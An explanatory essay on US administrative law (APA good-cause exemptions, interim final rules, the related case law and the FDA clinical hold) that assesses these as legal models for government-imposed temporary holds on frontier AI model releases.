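# Interim final rules, good-cause exemptions and clinical holds as models for temporary holds on frontier AI releases

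## How federal agencies make rules and when they may act first

US federal agencies write much of the law that companies and individuals have to follow. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency a task and some power to carry it out, and the agency then issues rules, which bind the public much as the statute does. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones before making the rule final. The Act also lets an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards, under conditions that Congress meant to be strict.

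Those conditions bear on any plan for a temporary hold on a frontier AI model. Such a hold is a binding government order that delays or suspends access to one of the most capable general-purpose models while officials examine a stated risk. A developer releases a model by letting people outside the company use it over the internet on computers it controls, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. The developer can switch off access to its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

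### The ordinary path

The Act's rulemaking section, now section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Rule making* (2023), requires an agency to start with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either the rule's terms or a description of the issues. Since a 2023 amendment, it must also link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. The agency then accepts written data, views or arguments from anyone interested. It need not hold a hearing unless another statute requires one. After considering these submissions, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, and the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. Amending or repealing a rule takes the same steps.

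An agency doesn't have to follow the majority of comments, and it may also draw on its own files and experience. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), the Supreme Court has said that the process gives the people affected fair warning and the agency a chance to catch its mistakes. For a "major" rule, roughly one with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more, a separate statute extends the wait before it takes effect from 30 days to 60. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that an agency can waive this longer wait too if it finds good cause.

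### Good cause

Under section 553(b)(B), an agency may skip notice and comment if it finds, "for good cause", that those steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include this finding and a brief statement of its reasons in the rule.

The statute defines none of them, so lawyers look to two documents from the time for their meaning. One is the House of Representatives (1946) committee report on the bill. The other is the Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), a guide for agencies. The Supreme Court has given the manual some weight because the department played a large part in drafting the Act.

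The House report and the Manual define "impracticable" slightly differently. In the House report, it means that public proceedings would "unavoidably" prevent the agency from doing its job on time. Under the Manual, notice need only impede due and timely action, which is a much looser test because nearly any procedure impedes an agency a little. The Manual's example is more demanding than its definition, however. In it, the Civil Aeronautics Board, then responsible for air safety rules, learns from an accident investigation that some of those rules need changing without delay. Because travellers' safety is at stake, the Board could find notice and comment impracticable and issue the new rules immediately. By then an accident has already happened, and investigators have traced it to something a rule can fix. An agency worried about what a new AI model might do would often have less evidence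 to put in its finding.

"Unnecessary" is the narrowest ground. Both documents limit it to minor or technical changes in which the public has no particular interest, so a rule that let the government stop AI releases could hardly qualify.

"Contrary to the public interest" is harder to define. The House committee treated it mostly as a supplement to the other two grounds, meant to ensure that public procedure does not unreasonably keep an agency from fulfilling its duty. The Manual treated it as a separate ground for cases in which advance notice would defeat the purpose of the rule. Its example is financial controls, which people could rush to get around if they had notice. The same problem could arise with AI, since a developer that read a proposed hold procedure might release a model early to avoid it. The agency would have to supply evidence that a developer would do so.

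The House report denied that the good-cause exception was an "escape clause" and called for agencies to publish a true and "supported or supportable" finding of necessity or emergency. But Congress did not expressly limit good cause to emergencies. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress considered and rejected a version confined to an unavoidable lack of time "or other emergency". The legislative history can therefore support either a narrow reading based on the committee's explanation or a broader one based on the words Congress enacted.

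The 30-day wait has its own exception in section 553(d)(3), which lets an agency shorten or drop the wait "for good cause found and published with the rule". The exception does not repeat the three grounds for skipping notice and comment. Comments give the public a say in what the rule contains, while the wait gives those affected time to prepare. The Manual therefore told agencies that skipping notice does not automatically cancel the 30 days, and that a rule meant to take effect immediately needs a good-cause finding for each. Some courts have since required less under (d)(3), weighing the need for speed against fairness to the people who must comply. In practice, agencies often offer one justification for both, and courts often accept this without discussion.

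### The other exemptions

Section 553 does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, or to matters of agency management, personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. For these subjects, the Act requires no notice, comment period or 30-day wait. The section covers three other kinds of rule but exempts them from notice and comment: interpretative rules, which give the agency's reading of existing law; general statements of policy; and rules of agency organisation, procedure or practice. Interpretative rules and policy statements are also exempt from the 30-day wait. Congress can also waive the usual requirements in another statute if it does so expressly.

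An agency that based a model hold on national security would probably look first to the military and foreign affairs exemption. The Manual interprets "military function" broadly, to cover military work by any agency, including civilian ones. The House committee interpreted "foreign affairs" more narrowly. The matter must affect relations with other governments in such a way that public rulemaking would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences", so work that merely extends beyond the border does not qualify. The exemption also applies only to the extent that the exempt subject is clearly and directly involved.

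A recent case suggests that some courts still enforce these limits. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes a February 2026 Justice Department rule on immigration appeals. The department argued that the rule was exempt from notice and comment because it was procedural and because it involved a foreign affairs function. A federal district court in Washington rejected both arguments for the central parts of the rule. The court reasoned that those parts changed the outcome for people outside the government, and that the foreign affairs argument would have exempted nearly every immigration rule. The government has appealed. If the reasoning stands, an agency could not avoid comments on a model-hold rule merely by labelling it procedural, because the rule would decide when a company may sell its product.

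### Interim and direct final rules

An agency with good cause can issue a rule without first seeking public comment, and can still ask for comments afterward. Agencies have developed two standard ways of doing this, neither of which is named in the APA.

To issue an interim final rule, an agency first finds good cause or relies on another exemption. It publishes that finding with the full text of the rule, which usually binds from the day of publication, and invites comments by a deadline. The agency then reads the comments and is supposed to publish a follow-up final rule that answers the significant ones and confirms, changes or withdraws the interim rule. Until then, the interim rule binds like any other. *Interim-Final Rules* (Asimow 1999) called this "making haste slowly" because the document is both a rule in force and the proposal for its own replacement. The idea goes back to a 1946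 House of Representatives report, which allowed an agency to issue a rule immediately and rely on "public reconsideration" afterwards if a benefit to the public depended on having the rule in place.

In 1983 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies take comments after issuing a rule whenever they skip advance comment as impracticable or contrary to the public interest. But it conceded that late comments are less likely to change an agency's mind about its basic choices, and that the rule's effects may by then be impossible to undo. The APA also sets no expiry date for interim rules, so they can remain in force even if the agency never finalizes them. A bill in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) would have ended them after 180 days unless the agency had started ordinary rulemaking.

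An agency issues a direct final rule when it expects no opposition. It publishes the rule with a future effective date and opens a comment period. The rule takes effect on that date unless someone submits an adverse comment, in which case the agency withdraws it beforehand and either starts again with an ordinary proposal or gives up. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe this as a way to test whether comments are in fact "unnecessary". The procedure would not work for a hold on AI releases, because any developer could force the agency to withdraw the rule by objecting.

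### Rules, orders and the power to issue them

The APA treats orders, which are decisions in particular cases, differently from rules. *Fundamental Concepts*, the opening chapter of the Manual, gives the Act's definitions of both. A rule is an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that carries out or prescribes law or policy. An order is the final disposition of any other matter, and explicitly includes licensing. Rulemaking resembles legislation because it concerns the future and depends mostly on policy, while adjudication, the process that produces an order, settles a person's past or present rights and depends more on facts about that person. Notice and comment apply only to rules. The Act requires a trial-like hearing for an order only where another statute calls for a hearing on the record, and it prescribes no fixed procedure for other orders.

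A command to one company to hold back one named model would probably be an order, because it would decide what a single party may do with a single product, based on evidence about that product. The case for treating it as an order would be even stronger if a statute required government permission for release. The APA counts almost any official permission as a licence, and suspending or limiting a licence as licensing, which ends in an order.

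That conclusion is only probable, because a rule can also apply to a single person. The Manual's examples are setting future rates for one named utility and approving one corporation's reorganisation, both of which the Act treats as rulemaking. A directive that set standing conditions for all of a developer's future models would begin to resemble those examples.

If a hold is an order, good cause matters mainly for the earlier rule that creates the hold procedure. That rule would specify who may impose a hold, on what evidence and for how long, and how the company can respond. Once the rule was in force, the agency would not need a new finding of good cause for each hold. The Food and Drug Administration's clinical hold, which delays or stops a drug trial, is an order of this kind. The government's June 2026 hold on two models from the AI company Anthropic also targeted particular products.

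Agencies may also need to act urgently when they issue orders. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend a licence, it must normally warn the holder in writing and give it a chance to comply. The Manual's chapter on section 9 of the Act, *Sanctions and Powers*, explains that the agency may skip the warning if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. After an aircraft accident, for instance, the authorities may suspend the pilot's licence while they investigate. Advocates of a model hold would want a similar power to stop a release quickly during an inquiry, before deciding who was at fault. But the provision applies only to licences, so a model hold based on it would need a law requiring one.

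Good cause excuses an agency from procedure but gives it no power that Congress has not granted. Under section 9, every rule, order and sanction must fall "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency" and have authority in law. The Manual accepts powers that are not explicit but can readily be inferred from a statute's framework, and the drafters changed "authorized by statute" to "authorized by law" so that treaties, court decisions and recognised administrative practice could also count. How far inference can stretch is a serious question for AI, where an agency might have to rely on a statute whose authors never thought about model releases. An agency that faced a real emergency and fully justified its finding of good cause could still lose in court if no law allowed it to stop the release.

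### Going to court

A company that objects to a rule or an order can ask a federal court to review it once the action is final, which the Department of Justice took to mean "finally operative and decisive". An interim final rule meets that test from the start. While the case is pending, the court may stay (postpone) the action, but only so far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury and after weighing the harm to others. If the court then finds that the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority or skipped a required procedure, the APA requires it to "set aside" the action unless the error was harmless. For a rule, courts have usually taken this to mean vacatur, which cancels the rule for everyone. Occasionally they leave a defective rule in force while the agency repairs it, and where the only fault was a missing 30-day wait, two appeals courts denied the rule effect only for those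 30 days. Vacatur is now in dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), the solicitor general told the Supreme Court in 2022 that a court may set a rule aside only for the parties before it, a position that Chief Justice Roberts called "fairly radical". In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Court curbed injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit but left the vacatur question open, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment explains. The dispute matters much less for a hold on one company's model than for a rule that covers a whole industry, because the company that sues over a hold is the one that needs the relief.

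## 1946 to 2014: what courts accepted as good cause

Because Congress did not define good cause, judges have worked out its meaning case by case. Most of the important rulings come from the federal courts of appeals, including the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to national rules. A Congressional Research Service survey of the cases found wide agreement that the exception should be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced". Agencies have still won when they could show that spending months on public comments, or merely announcing a rule, would do real damage.

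### Price controls

The government's clearest early wins came from the price controls of the 1970s. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon froze most prices, rents and wages for 90 days. The Atlanta Falcons football team had already sold more than 41,000 season tickets at increased prices, and the government sued to make the team refund the increases. The team argued, among other things, that the President had skipped the notice that the APA requires. Judge Hastings (1974) rejected this argument in *DeRieux v. Five Smiths, Inc.*, writing for the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals, which Congress had created to hear price-control cases. He wrote that advance notice of a freeze would have caused "a massive rush to raise prices", with each increase leading to another.

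Hastings required little proof of good cause. The President's order contained no finding of good cause. The budget director, George Shultz, thought that talk of a freeze had already pushed prices up, but admitted he had no strong evidence. Hastings considered the danger so obvious that he excused the missing finding as a technical violation.

In December 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, the Cost of Living Council let producers charge a dollar more per barrel for "old" crude oil, the cheaper of two categories of domestic oil. The council said it had skipped comments to provide "immediate guidance and information" about its decisions. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and another plaintiff sued. In *Nader v. Sawhill* (1975), Chief Judge Tamm, writing for the same court, agreed with Nader that an exception this broad would defeat the requirement to take comments. But he upheld the price increase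 for a reason that officials gave only after the lawsuit began. Producers who knew that a higher price was coming could have held back oil until then, worsening the shortage. Tamm treated the council's failure to publish this reason as another technical violation, and warned that the court would not tolerate repeated ones.

Energy officials used almost the same phrase about immediate guidance in April 1974, when they changed how refiners could spread the cost of crude oil across their products. They had overlooked how the expiry of the main price-control statute would affect their formula, and they issued the change on the day the statute expired. They later argued that the approaching date had created an emergency. Judge Ingraham ruled against them in *Mobil Oil Corporation v. Department of Energy* (1979). "A mere recital of good cause does not create good cause," he wrote, and the expiry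 was no surprise.

The government did better in a second Mobil case, the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals' *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Dept. of Energy* (1983). Early in 1974 officials had allowed filling stations to add up to three cents a gallon for their own costs. Refiner-run stations faced extra restrictions and mostly did not add the three cents, so independent stations had to forgo the increase or charge more than the refiners. Officials then issued a rule, without taking comments, to equalise prices. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court accepted that advance notice could have caused price discrimination and other disruption in a market already in crisis.

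In the price cases that the government won, businesses could have acted on the announcement within hours and caused the harm that the rule was supposed to prevent. Courts have been much less willing to accept this argument outside price controls.

### Court orders, accidents and attacks

A court order can also create an emergency for an agency. In April 1979 a federal court in Arkansas ruled that the Department of Agriculture was enforcing different inspection speeds in different poultry plants, and told it to apply uniform standards "forthwith". Ten days later the department published two final rules that took effect immediately. One set uniform maximum speeds, and the other created a new inspection method in which two inspectors examined each chicken. The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, challenged both rules.

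In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Block* (1981), Judge Tamm, writing for the D.C. Circuit, accepted that the emergency was real. Without new standards, inspectors would have fallen back on outdated guidelines, which would have disrupted processors and probably led to poultry shortages or higher prices. But he saw no reason for the Department of Agriculture to make such broad rules permanent without comments, and he doubted that the new inspection method was a necessary response to the court order. He let both rules stand as interim rules and told the department to begin ordinary rulemaking. The department had invited comments for 90 days after publication, which he called "laudable" but not a replacement for comments beforehand.

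Tamm contrasted the poultry rules with two interim rules that other courts had struck down. Social Security officials had 14 months between the enactment of new amendments and their effective date, but claimed that they had no time for comments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been under a court order for more than two years before it issued its rule for steelmakers. Both agencies had advance notice and time to prepare, while the Department of Agriculture had ten days.

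An emergency, then, may justify a temporary rule where it would not justify a permanent one. But in *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit said that a rule's limited duration "cannot in itself justify" omitting notice and comment. The agency won because other factors also favoured it, including a record it had compiled in an earlier proceeding. Likewise, the short duration of a temporary hold on an AI model would help its advocates' case, but they would need further justification.

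In the first nine months of 1994, Hawaii had seven helicopter accidents, which killed four people. Citing "an escalation of air tour accidents", the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency rule, *Air Tour Operators in the State of Hawaii* (1994), that barred most tour flights below 1,500 feet and required flotation gear. The FAA published the rule on 26 September without seeking comments in advance and asked for them afterwards. It still gave operators 30 days to prepare before the rule took effect on 26 October.

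The operators' association sued, and in 1995 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the agency's finding of good cause. The agency had unusually good evidence. It could count recent accidents and point to contributing causes it could regulate, such as low flying and missing survival equipment. Milder measures had also failed. The FAA recalled in a later notice that accidents had increased despite voluntary steps by some operators and more government inspections.

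The operators had objected that clouds are common at 1,500 feet in Hawaii and that the minimum altitude would therefore cause crashes. A later Johns Hopkins University study gave them some support. AviationPros' *Sightseeing Helicopter Crashes in Hawaii Decrease* reports the study's finding that crashes fell by 47% after the rule but a larger share were fatal, because more crashes happened in poor visibility. Medical Xpress (2009) quotes the study's director, Susan Baker, as urging the agency to reconsider the altitude limit. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the rule caused either change. Still, the operators had relevant knowledge of flying in Hawaii, and a comment period would have let them explain it before the limit took effect. An AI developer might likewise know that a hold would interrupt security fixes or leave customers on an older, less safe model.

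In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule, issued without notice and comment, on suspending and revoking pilots' certificates for security reasons. The judges cited the "legitimate concern over the threat of further terrorist acts involving aircraft" after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Jifry* is probably the most useful of the older cases for a government that wanted to create a hold procedure quickly. The rule dealt with decisions about individual pilots, much as a hold procedure would deal with individual models, and the harm still lay in the future. But the attacks had already shown that terrorists could use aircraft to kill thousands of people, whereas an agency worried about an AI model would usually have to argue from test results.

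### Claims that failed

In 1989, the FAA lost a safety case about parachuting, *San Diego Air Sports Center v. FAA*. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency could not claim good cause after waiting two years to issue its emergency rules. An agency with a sound safety concern can therefore lose the right to skip public comment if it delays.

*Tennessee Gas Pipeline v. FERC* (1992) is the main case on how much evidence an agency needs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) wanted pipeline companies to disclose more and give notice before they built new facilities or replaced old ones. It proposed a rule for comment, but also issued an interim rule that bound the companies in the meantime. FERC argued that without the interim rule, companies would rush to build before the final rule and damage the environment. The D.C. Circuit accepted that prices could change quickly in response to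 news of a rule, but pointed out that companies plan construction projects well in advance and take time to build them. FERC offered only its own expertise, with no evidence that companies would or could speed up their projects, and the court ruled that this was not enough.

The Ninth Circuit went further in 2018 and 2021, when the Department of Homeland Security claimed that advance notice of stricter asylum rules would cause a surge of people at the border. The judges reasoned that announcing a restriction will often, or even always, cause some temporary increase in the activity being restricted. If that were enough, agencies could skip public comment on most restrictive rules, so the judges wanted stronger evidence that the surge would happen.

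In *Utility Solid Waste Activities Group v. EPA* (2001), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA should have taken comments before amending a rule on PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The EPA had treated the amendment as a correction that needed none. Like the House committee in 1946, the court read "unnecessary" to cover only routine decisions that matter little to industry or the public.

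Two later D.C. Circuit cases concerned money. In January 2012 the EPA issued an interim final rule that let makers of heavy-duty diesel engines sell engines that exceeded emission limits if they paid a penalty. Other manufacturers objected, and in *Mack Trucks, Inc., et al. v. EPA* (2012) the D.C. Circuit held that none of the three grounds for good cause applied and vacated the rule. According to the 2016 edition of the Congressional Research Service survey, the court thought the EPA was trying "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". New regulations nearly always cost somebody money, so accepting financial harm to one company as good cause would have made the exemption available for almost any rule.

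In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) feared that a fund for telephone services for people with hearing loss was paying out too fast. The court agreed that the rate was unsustainable and a "cause for concern", but found it "hardly a crisis". The judges said an agency does not have to recite a particular formula, but needs "something more than an unsupported assertion". Financial trouble can sometimes be enough. In 1982 the same court let the government postpone enrolment in federal employees' health insurance without first taking public comments, because unexpected court rulings threatened the programme's stability. The FCC could not show a similar surprise or how close its fund was to collapse.

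### The sex-offender registration cases

In 2006 Congress passed the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act, which required people convicted of sex offences to register, and left it to the Attorney General to specify how it would apply to those convicted earlier. In February 2007, seven months after the Act became law, he issued an interim rule that applied it to all of them immediately. He said that this would end uncertainty about whom the Act covered, and that waiting for comments would endanger the public. Defendants charged with failing to register challenged the rule in many cases, and judges disagreed about whether those two reasons amounted to good cause.

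The Eleventh Circuit accepted the public-safety reason in *United States v. Dean* (2010). The Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Cain* (2009) and the Third Circuit in *United States v. Reynolds* (2013) held that the Attorney General lacked good cause. The Fifth Circuit also found no good cause in *United States v. Johnson* (2011), but ruled against the defendant because the error had not harmed him.

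Supporters of the rule could argue that some unregistered offenders would commit new crimes and that every month without the rule increased the risk, but Congress passed the whole Act for that reason. If an agency could skip comments by repeating a safety statute's purpose, it could do so for almost every rule under that statute. *Reynolds* therefore required facts showing why this harm, at this time, justified skipping comments. In *United States v. Brewer* (2014), the Eighth Circuit similarly asked the government to "point to something specific" that illustrated the harm from following the usual procedure. The seven months that had already passed also made the claim of urgency harder to believe. Courts have not accepted uncertainty as good cause by itself, because any new rule can resolve some uncertainty.

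These reasons make *Dean* the weaker precedent, though it shows that some judges will accept a fairly general claim of danger when the danger is grave. A government lawyer defending an AI rule would cite it, and the developer's lawyer would answer with *Cain*, *Reynolds*, *Johnson* and *Brewer*.

*Johnson* and *Reynolds* also differed over what should happen when an agency lacks good cause. The Fifth Circuit excused the failure to take comments as harmless error because it was satisfied that the failure had made no difference in Johnson's case. The Third Circuit followed the more common view, that a complete failure to take comments is not harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect. People who never had the chance to comment can hardly prove what their comments would have changed. The Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Little Sisters* made it easier for an agency to protect its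 policy by taking comments later and then issuing a final rule.

The courts also disagreed over the standard of review, meaning how much weight to give the agency's own view that good cause exists. The Sixth Circuit appears to have decided the question *de novo*, giving the Attorney General's view no special weight. The Fifth Circuit applied the more lenient "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which asks whether the agency's action and explanation were reasonable. In *Sorenson*, the D.C. Circuit decided for itself what the law required but reviewed the agency's findings of fact under the lenient standard.

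Lawyers have argued at length about which standard is right, but it is unclear how many outcomes depended on it. In *Johnson*, the Attorney General failed to establish good cause even under the lenient standard. Courts' narrow reading of the exception seems to have mattered more than the choice of standard.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes independently, without deferring to an agency's reading, while continuing to review its factual findings and policy choices leniently. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this "likely settles" the disagreement in favour of something close to *Sorenson*. For an AI rule, a court would then give the agency some latitude on what its tests showed a model could do, but would decide for itself whether that kind of danger legally justified skipping public comment. The two questions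 could be hard to separate, since whether a threat is urgent depends on both the facts and the meaning of the statute.

### The tests, applied to a dangerous model

Judges in these cases repeatedly ask whether the agency identified a specific harm, put facts in the record, showed that delay would cause the harm, acted promptly, and avoided creating the emergency itself. They do not apply these questions as a formula. An agency would face them if it issued a rule, effective immediately, that created a hold procedure or stopped a whole class of AI releases. A hold on one named model would probably be an order, which needs no finding of good cause, but a court could still set it aside as arbitrary if the agency had no evidence.

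A statement that advanced AI threatens public safety would fail the first test for the same reason the Attorney General failed in *Reynolds*. A high score on a biology exam would not help much either, because it does not show what somebody could do with the model. A controlled trial could be far more persuasive. If people without laboratory training completed the difficult steps of making a dangerous virus with the model's help, and a similar group with only ordinary internet access could not, the agency could say what the harm was and how the model contributed to it. The developer would probably answer that success in a trial does not mean anyone will try the same thing outside it. The agency would need some reply, such as evidence that criminals had already tried to use earlier models this way.

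The agency would have to put its test methods, results and reasoning in the record when it issued the rule. After *Tennessee Gas*, it could not rely on its experts' worry alone. It also should not count on being allowed to supply its best reason later, as officials did in *Nader*. The developer's own safety report would be excellent evidence if it acknowledged the dangerous ability, since the company could hardly dispute it. An unexplained risk rating would carry little weight, even if it came from a respected institute. If some results might show attackers what to do, the agency could publish a summary and offer the judges the details in private, but it would still need those details.

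Even a well-documented danger does not justify skipping comments unless waiting would make matters worse. The agency's case would be strongest if a developer planned to publish a model's weights within days, because nobody could recall the copies afterwards. If the release were six months away, there would be time for comments. If the weights had been public for a year, a hold could do little about existing copies, and the agency would have to explain what an immediate rule would still prevent.

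The agency might also have to consider a shorter comment process before skipping comment entirely. In *Riverbend Farms v. Madigan* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let the Department of Agriculture skip the 30-day wait before its weekly limits on orange shipments took effect, because the department could not predict the market a month ahead. But the department lacked good cause to leave the public out, since it could have announced its weekly meetings and taken comments there. In 1981 the Eighth Circuit upheld a rule issued after a shortened comment period. Airlines had failed, for the first time, to agree on how to share landing slots at Washington's National Airport, and the winter holidays were approaching. An agency with three weeks before a model release might have to explain why it could not take comments for ten days.

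The agency could reply that any notice would prompt developers to release early. Training a frontier model takes months, so, as with building a pipeline, a proposed rule could not make it happen overnight. Once the model is ready, however, a company can publish the weights or open access very quickly, which makes the release more like a change in oil prices. The agency would still need evidence about the specific developers, such as a message proposing to launch early to beat the rule, or an earlier case of a company doing so. Relying on a general prediction that companies dislike regulation would conflict with *Tennessee Gas* and the asylum cases.

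Courts have set no fixed deadline for acting promptly. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation for a pandemic rule. Lower courts have rejected claims of good cause after delays of six to eight months, and the two years in *San Diego Air Sports* were plainly too long. An agency that received alarming test results in March and issued a rule in April would have a strong claim. If it waited until November, it would need to explain the delay, for instance by showing that it had repeated the tests because the first results were doubtful. That would at least be a better excuse than a staff shortage, which courts do not accept by itself.

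The last question is whether the agency created its own emergency. Officials who had known about a risk for years could not easily call it a surprise the day before a release, just as the energy officials in the 1979 Mobil case could not call an expiry date a surprise. They would have a better claim if the new model had an ability that earlier tests gave no reason to expect, or if thieves had just stolen its weights. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *The "Good Cause" Exemption from APA Rulemaking Requirements*, advised agencies to consider using ordinary notice and comment to set general criteria for "foreseeable, recurring situations that require emergency action". Companies now release powerful models regularly, so an agency that had never taken comments on when it would stop a release would have to explain why it had waited for an emergency.

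## 1962 to 2026: the clinical hold on drug trials

A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official can impose a clinical hold on a drug trial by telephone, without a hearing, before or during the trial. The FDA took public comments on the criteria for holds in advance, much as the Administrative Conference advised for recurring emergencies. This makes the clinical hold an obvious model for a temporary hold on AI releases.

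### From thalidomide to a statute

A company may not distribute a new drug across state lines until FDA approves it. But FDA will not approve a drug without evidence from tests on people, so the law exempts drugs supplied for trials. A clinical hold delays or suspends that exemption for a particular trial.

The modern system dates from 1962, when Congress responded to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects. The Kefauver–Harris amendments required manufacturers to submit clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness before marketing a drug, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Three decades drug regulation and legislation*. They also let FDA attach conditions to the exemption that allowed trials of unapproved drugs, such as requiring reports of animal studies before anyone took the drug. The amendments did not mention clinical holds, which FDA developed in practice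 and wrote into its regulations in March 1987.

Several commenters welcomed written rules but wanted more protection than FDA had proposed. One asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of any other kind. Another accepted that a safety hold might have to take effect at once, but wanted all other holds to wait until the company had used up its appeals, including a hearing. FDA refused both requests in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, its published explanation of the 1987 rules. Its reviewers had only 30 days to examine a proposed trial before it could start, and afterwards the company could change the trial significantly without advance notice. FDA argued that reviewers on this timetable needed an informal procedure.

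FDA made some concessions. It promised to name the trials that a hold covered and to explain its reasons in writing, although it also extended its deadline for the explanation from 15 days to 30. If only one of several investigators (the people who conduct a trial) was unqualified, FDA would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part of the trial.

Congress put clinical holds into the statute in November 1997, through the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act. Section 505(i)(3) of the drug act (21 U.S.C. 355(i)(3)) lets FDA prohibit a trial "at any time" if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants, or for other reasons that FDA has set by regulation. FDA must specify the basis for the hold. If the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) asks in writing for the hold to be removed, FDA must give it a written decision with reasons within 30 days.

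FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) described the Act as verifying the agency's authority and endorsing the grounds for holds already in its regulations. A sponsor can still argue that FDA has misused the power, but it can hardly argue now that Congress never granted it. FDA added the new 30-day deadline to its regulations by direct final rule.

### Before the trial starts

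A sponsor first files an investigational new drug application, which describes the drug, the laboratory and animal results, the planned trial and the people who will run it. Under the current regulations (eCFR), the application takes effect and the trial may begin 30 days after FDA receives the application, unless FDA imposes a hold. FDA can clear the trial sooner, but the trial doesn't need FDA's approval to begin.

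FDA must try to resolve a problem with the sponsor before it orders a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), the internal procedure of the centre that reviews biological products such as vaccines, tells staff to aim to request missing information by day 21. Staff send their recommendation to a division director at least two business days before the deadline, and the director decides. If staff try to reach the sponsor and fail, FDA may impose the hold without discussing the problem with the sponsor first.

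In guidance from 2000, FDA told sponsors that these discussions resolve most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients. Counts of holds therefore understate how much the power to impose them affects trials. For example, a sponsor that hears on day 21 that its trial has too few blood tests will usually add more, and no hold is recorded.

The permitted grounds for a hold depend on the phase of the trial. Phase 1 trials usually give a drug to a small number of people, mainly to learn about its safety. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tests it in larger groups to support an application for approval. In any phase, FDA may impose a hold if participants would face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the investigators are unqualified, or if the brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading,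 wrong or materially incomplete. A ground added later covers some trials of drugs for life-threatening diseases, if the trials exclude men or women who could have children on the grounds that the drug might harm fertility or a foetus.

FDA can also hold a trial because the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks. This ground is powerful because FDA can stop the trial until the sponsor supplies that information, without having to show that the drug is dangerous.

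In Phases 2 and 3, FDA may also place a hold on a trial that is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Some commenters in 1987 thought the agency should not stop a trial merely for bad science. FDA replied that a trial with no scientific value exposes people to risk for nothing, but it accepted that "clearly" put a substantial burden on the agency. It did not apply this ground to Phase 1 because it wanted to avoid impeding early research. FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* noted that only 20% of new compounds tested under investigational new drug applications reached an application for approval.

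Special grounds apply to expanded access, which gives patients an experimental drug mainly as treatment, and to trials that lack the controls needed for strong evidence. FDA may stop such a trial if, for instance, it is drawing patients away from a better one. The last ground for these trials is much vaguer and lets FDA stop one if the Commissioner decides that it would not be in the public interest.

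Most reasons for holds are more concrete, so the sponsor knows what to fix. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples such as a product that cannot remain chemically stable throughout the trial, or animal studies that do not support the proposed dose or length of treatment. Another example is a plan to dose every participant at the same time with a drug that has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction.

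### What the order does

FDA may first notify the sponsor of a hold by telephone or email. It identifies the trials affected and briefly gives its reasons, then sends a fuller written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days. The biologics centre's staff must also set out the steps the sponsor should take. They may arrange a follow-up call to clarify the problem, but the sponsor is not allowed to use it to contest the hold.

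If a clinical hold is imposed before a trial begins, nobody may receive the drug. If the trial is under way, the sponsor may not enrol new participants, and those already taking the drug should stop unless FDA specifically lets them continue for their safety. FDA can therefore stop a trial from growing without taking the drug away from patients whom sudden withdrawal might harm.

The biologics centre distinguishes a full hold, which stops all the trials under an application, from a partial hold, which stops only some trials or part of a trial, for example by allowing three months of treatment but not a year. A partial hold can still do serious commercial damage. In September 2026 FDA imposed one on the epilepsy drug opakalim, a few weeks after Biohaven had sold its rights to the drug. *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven’s epilepsy drug* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that some analysts thought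 the affected study was necessary for approval.

### Getting a hold lifted

To get a hold removed, the sponsor sends a "complete response" that addresses every issue in FDA's letter. FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons. But FDA also decides whether the response is complete. If it finds something missing, it must tell the sponsor within 30 days, and the period for deciding on the hold starts only when FDA receives a response it accepts as complete. The statute gives some support for this practice by requiring a sponsor's request to contain sufficient information to support removing the hold.

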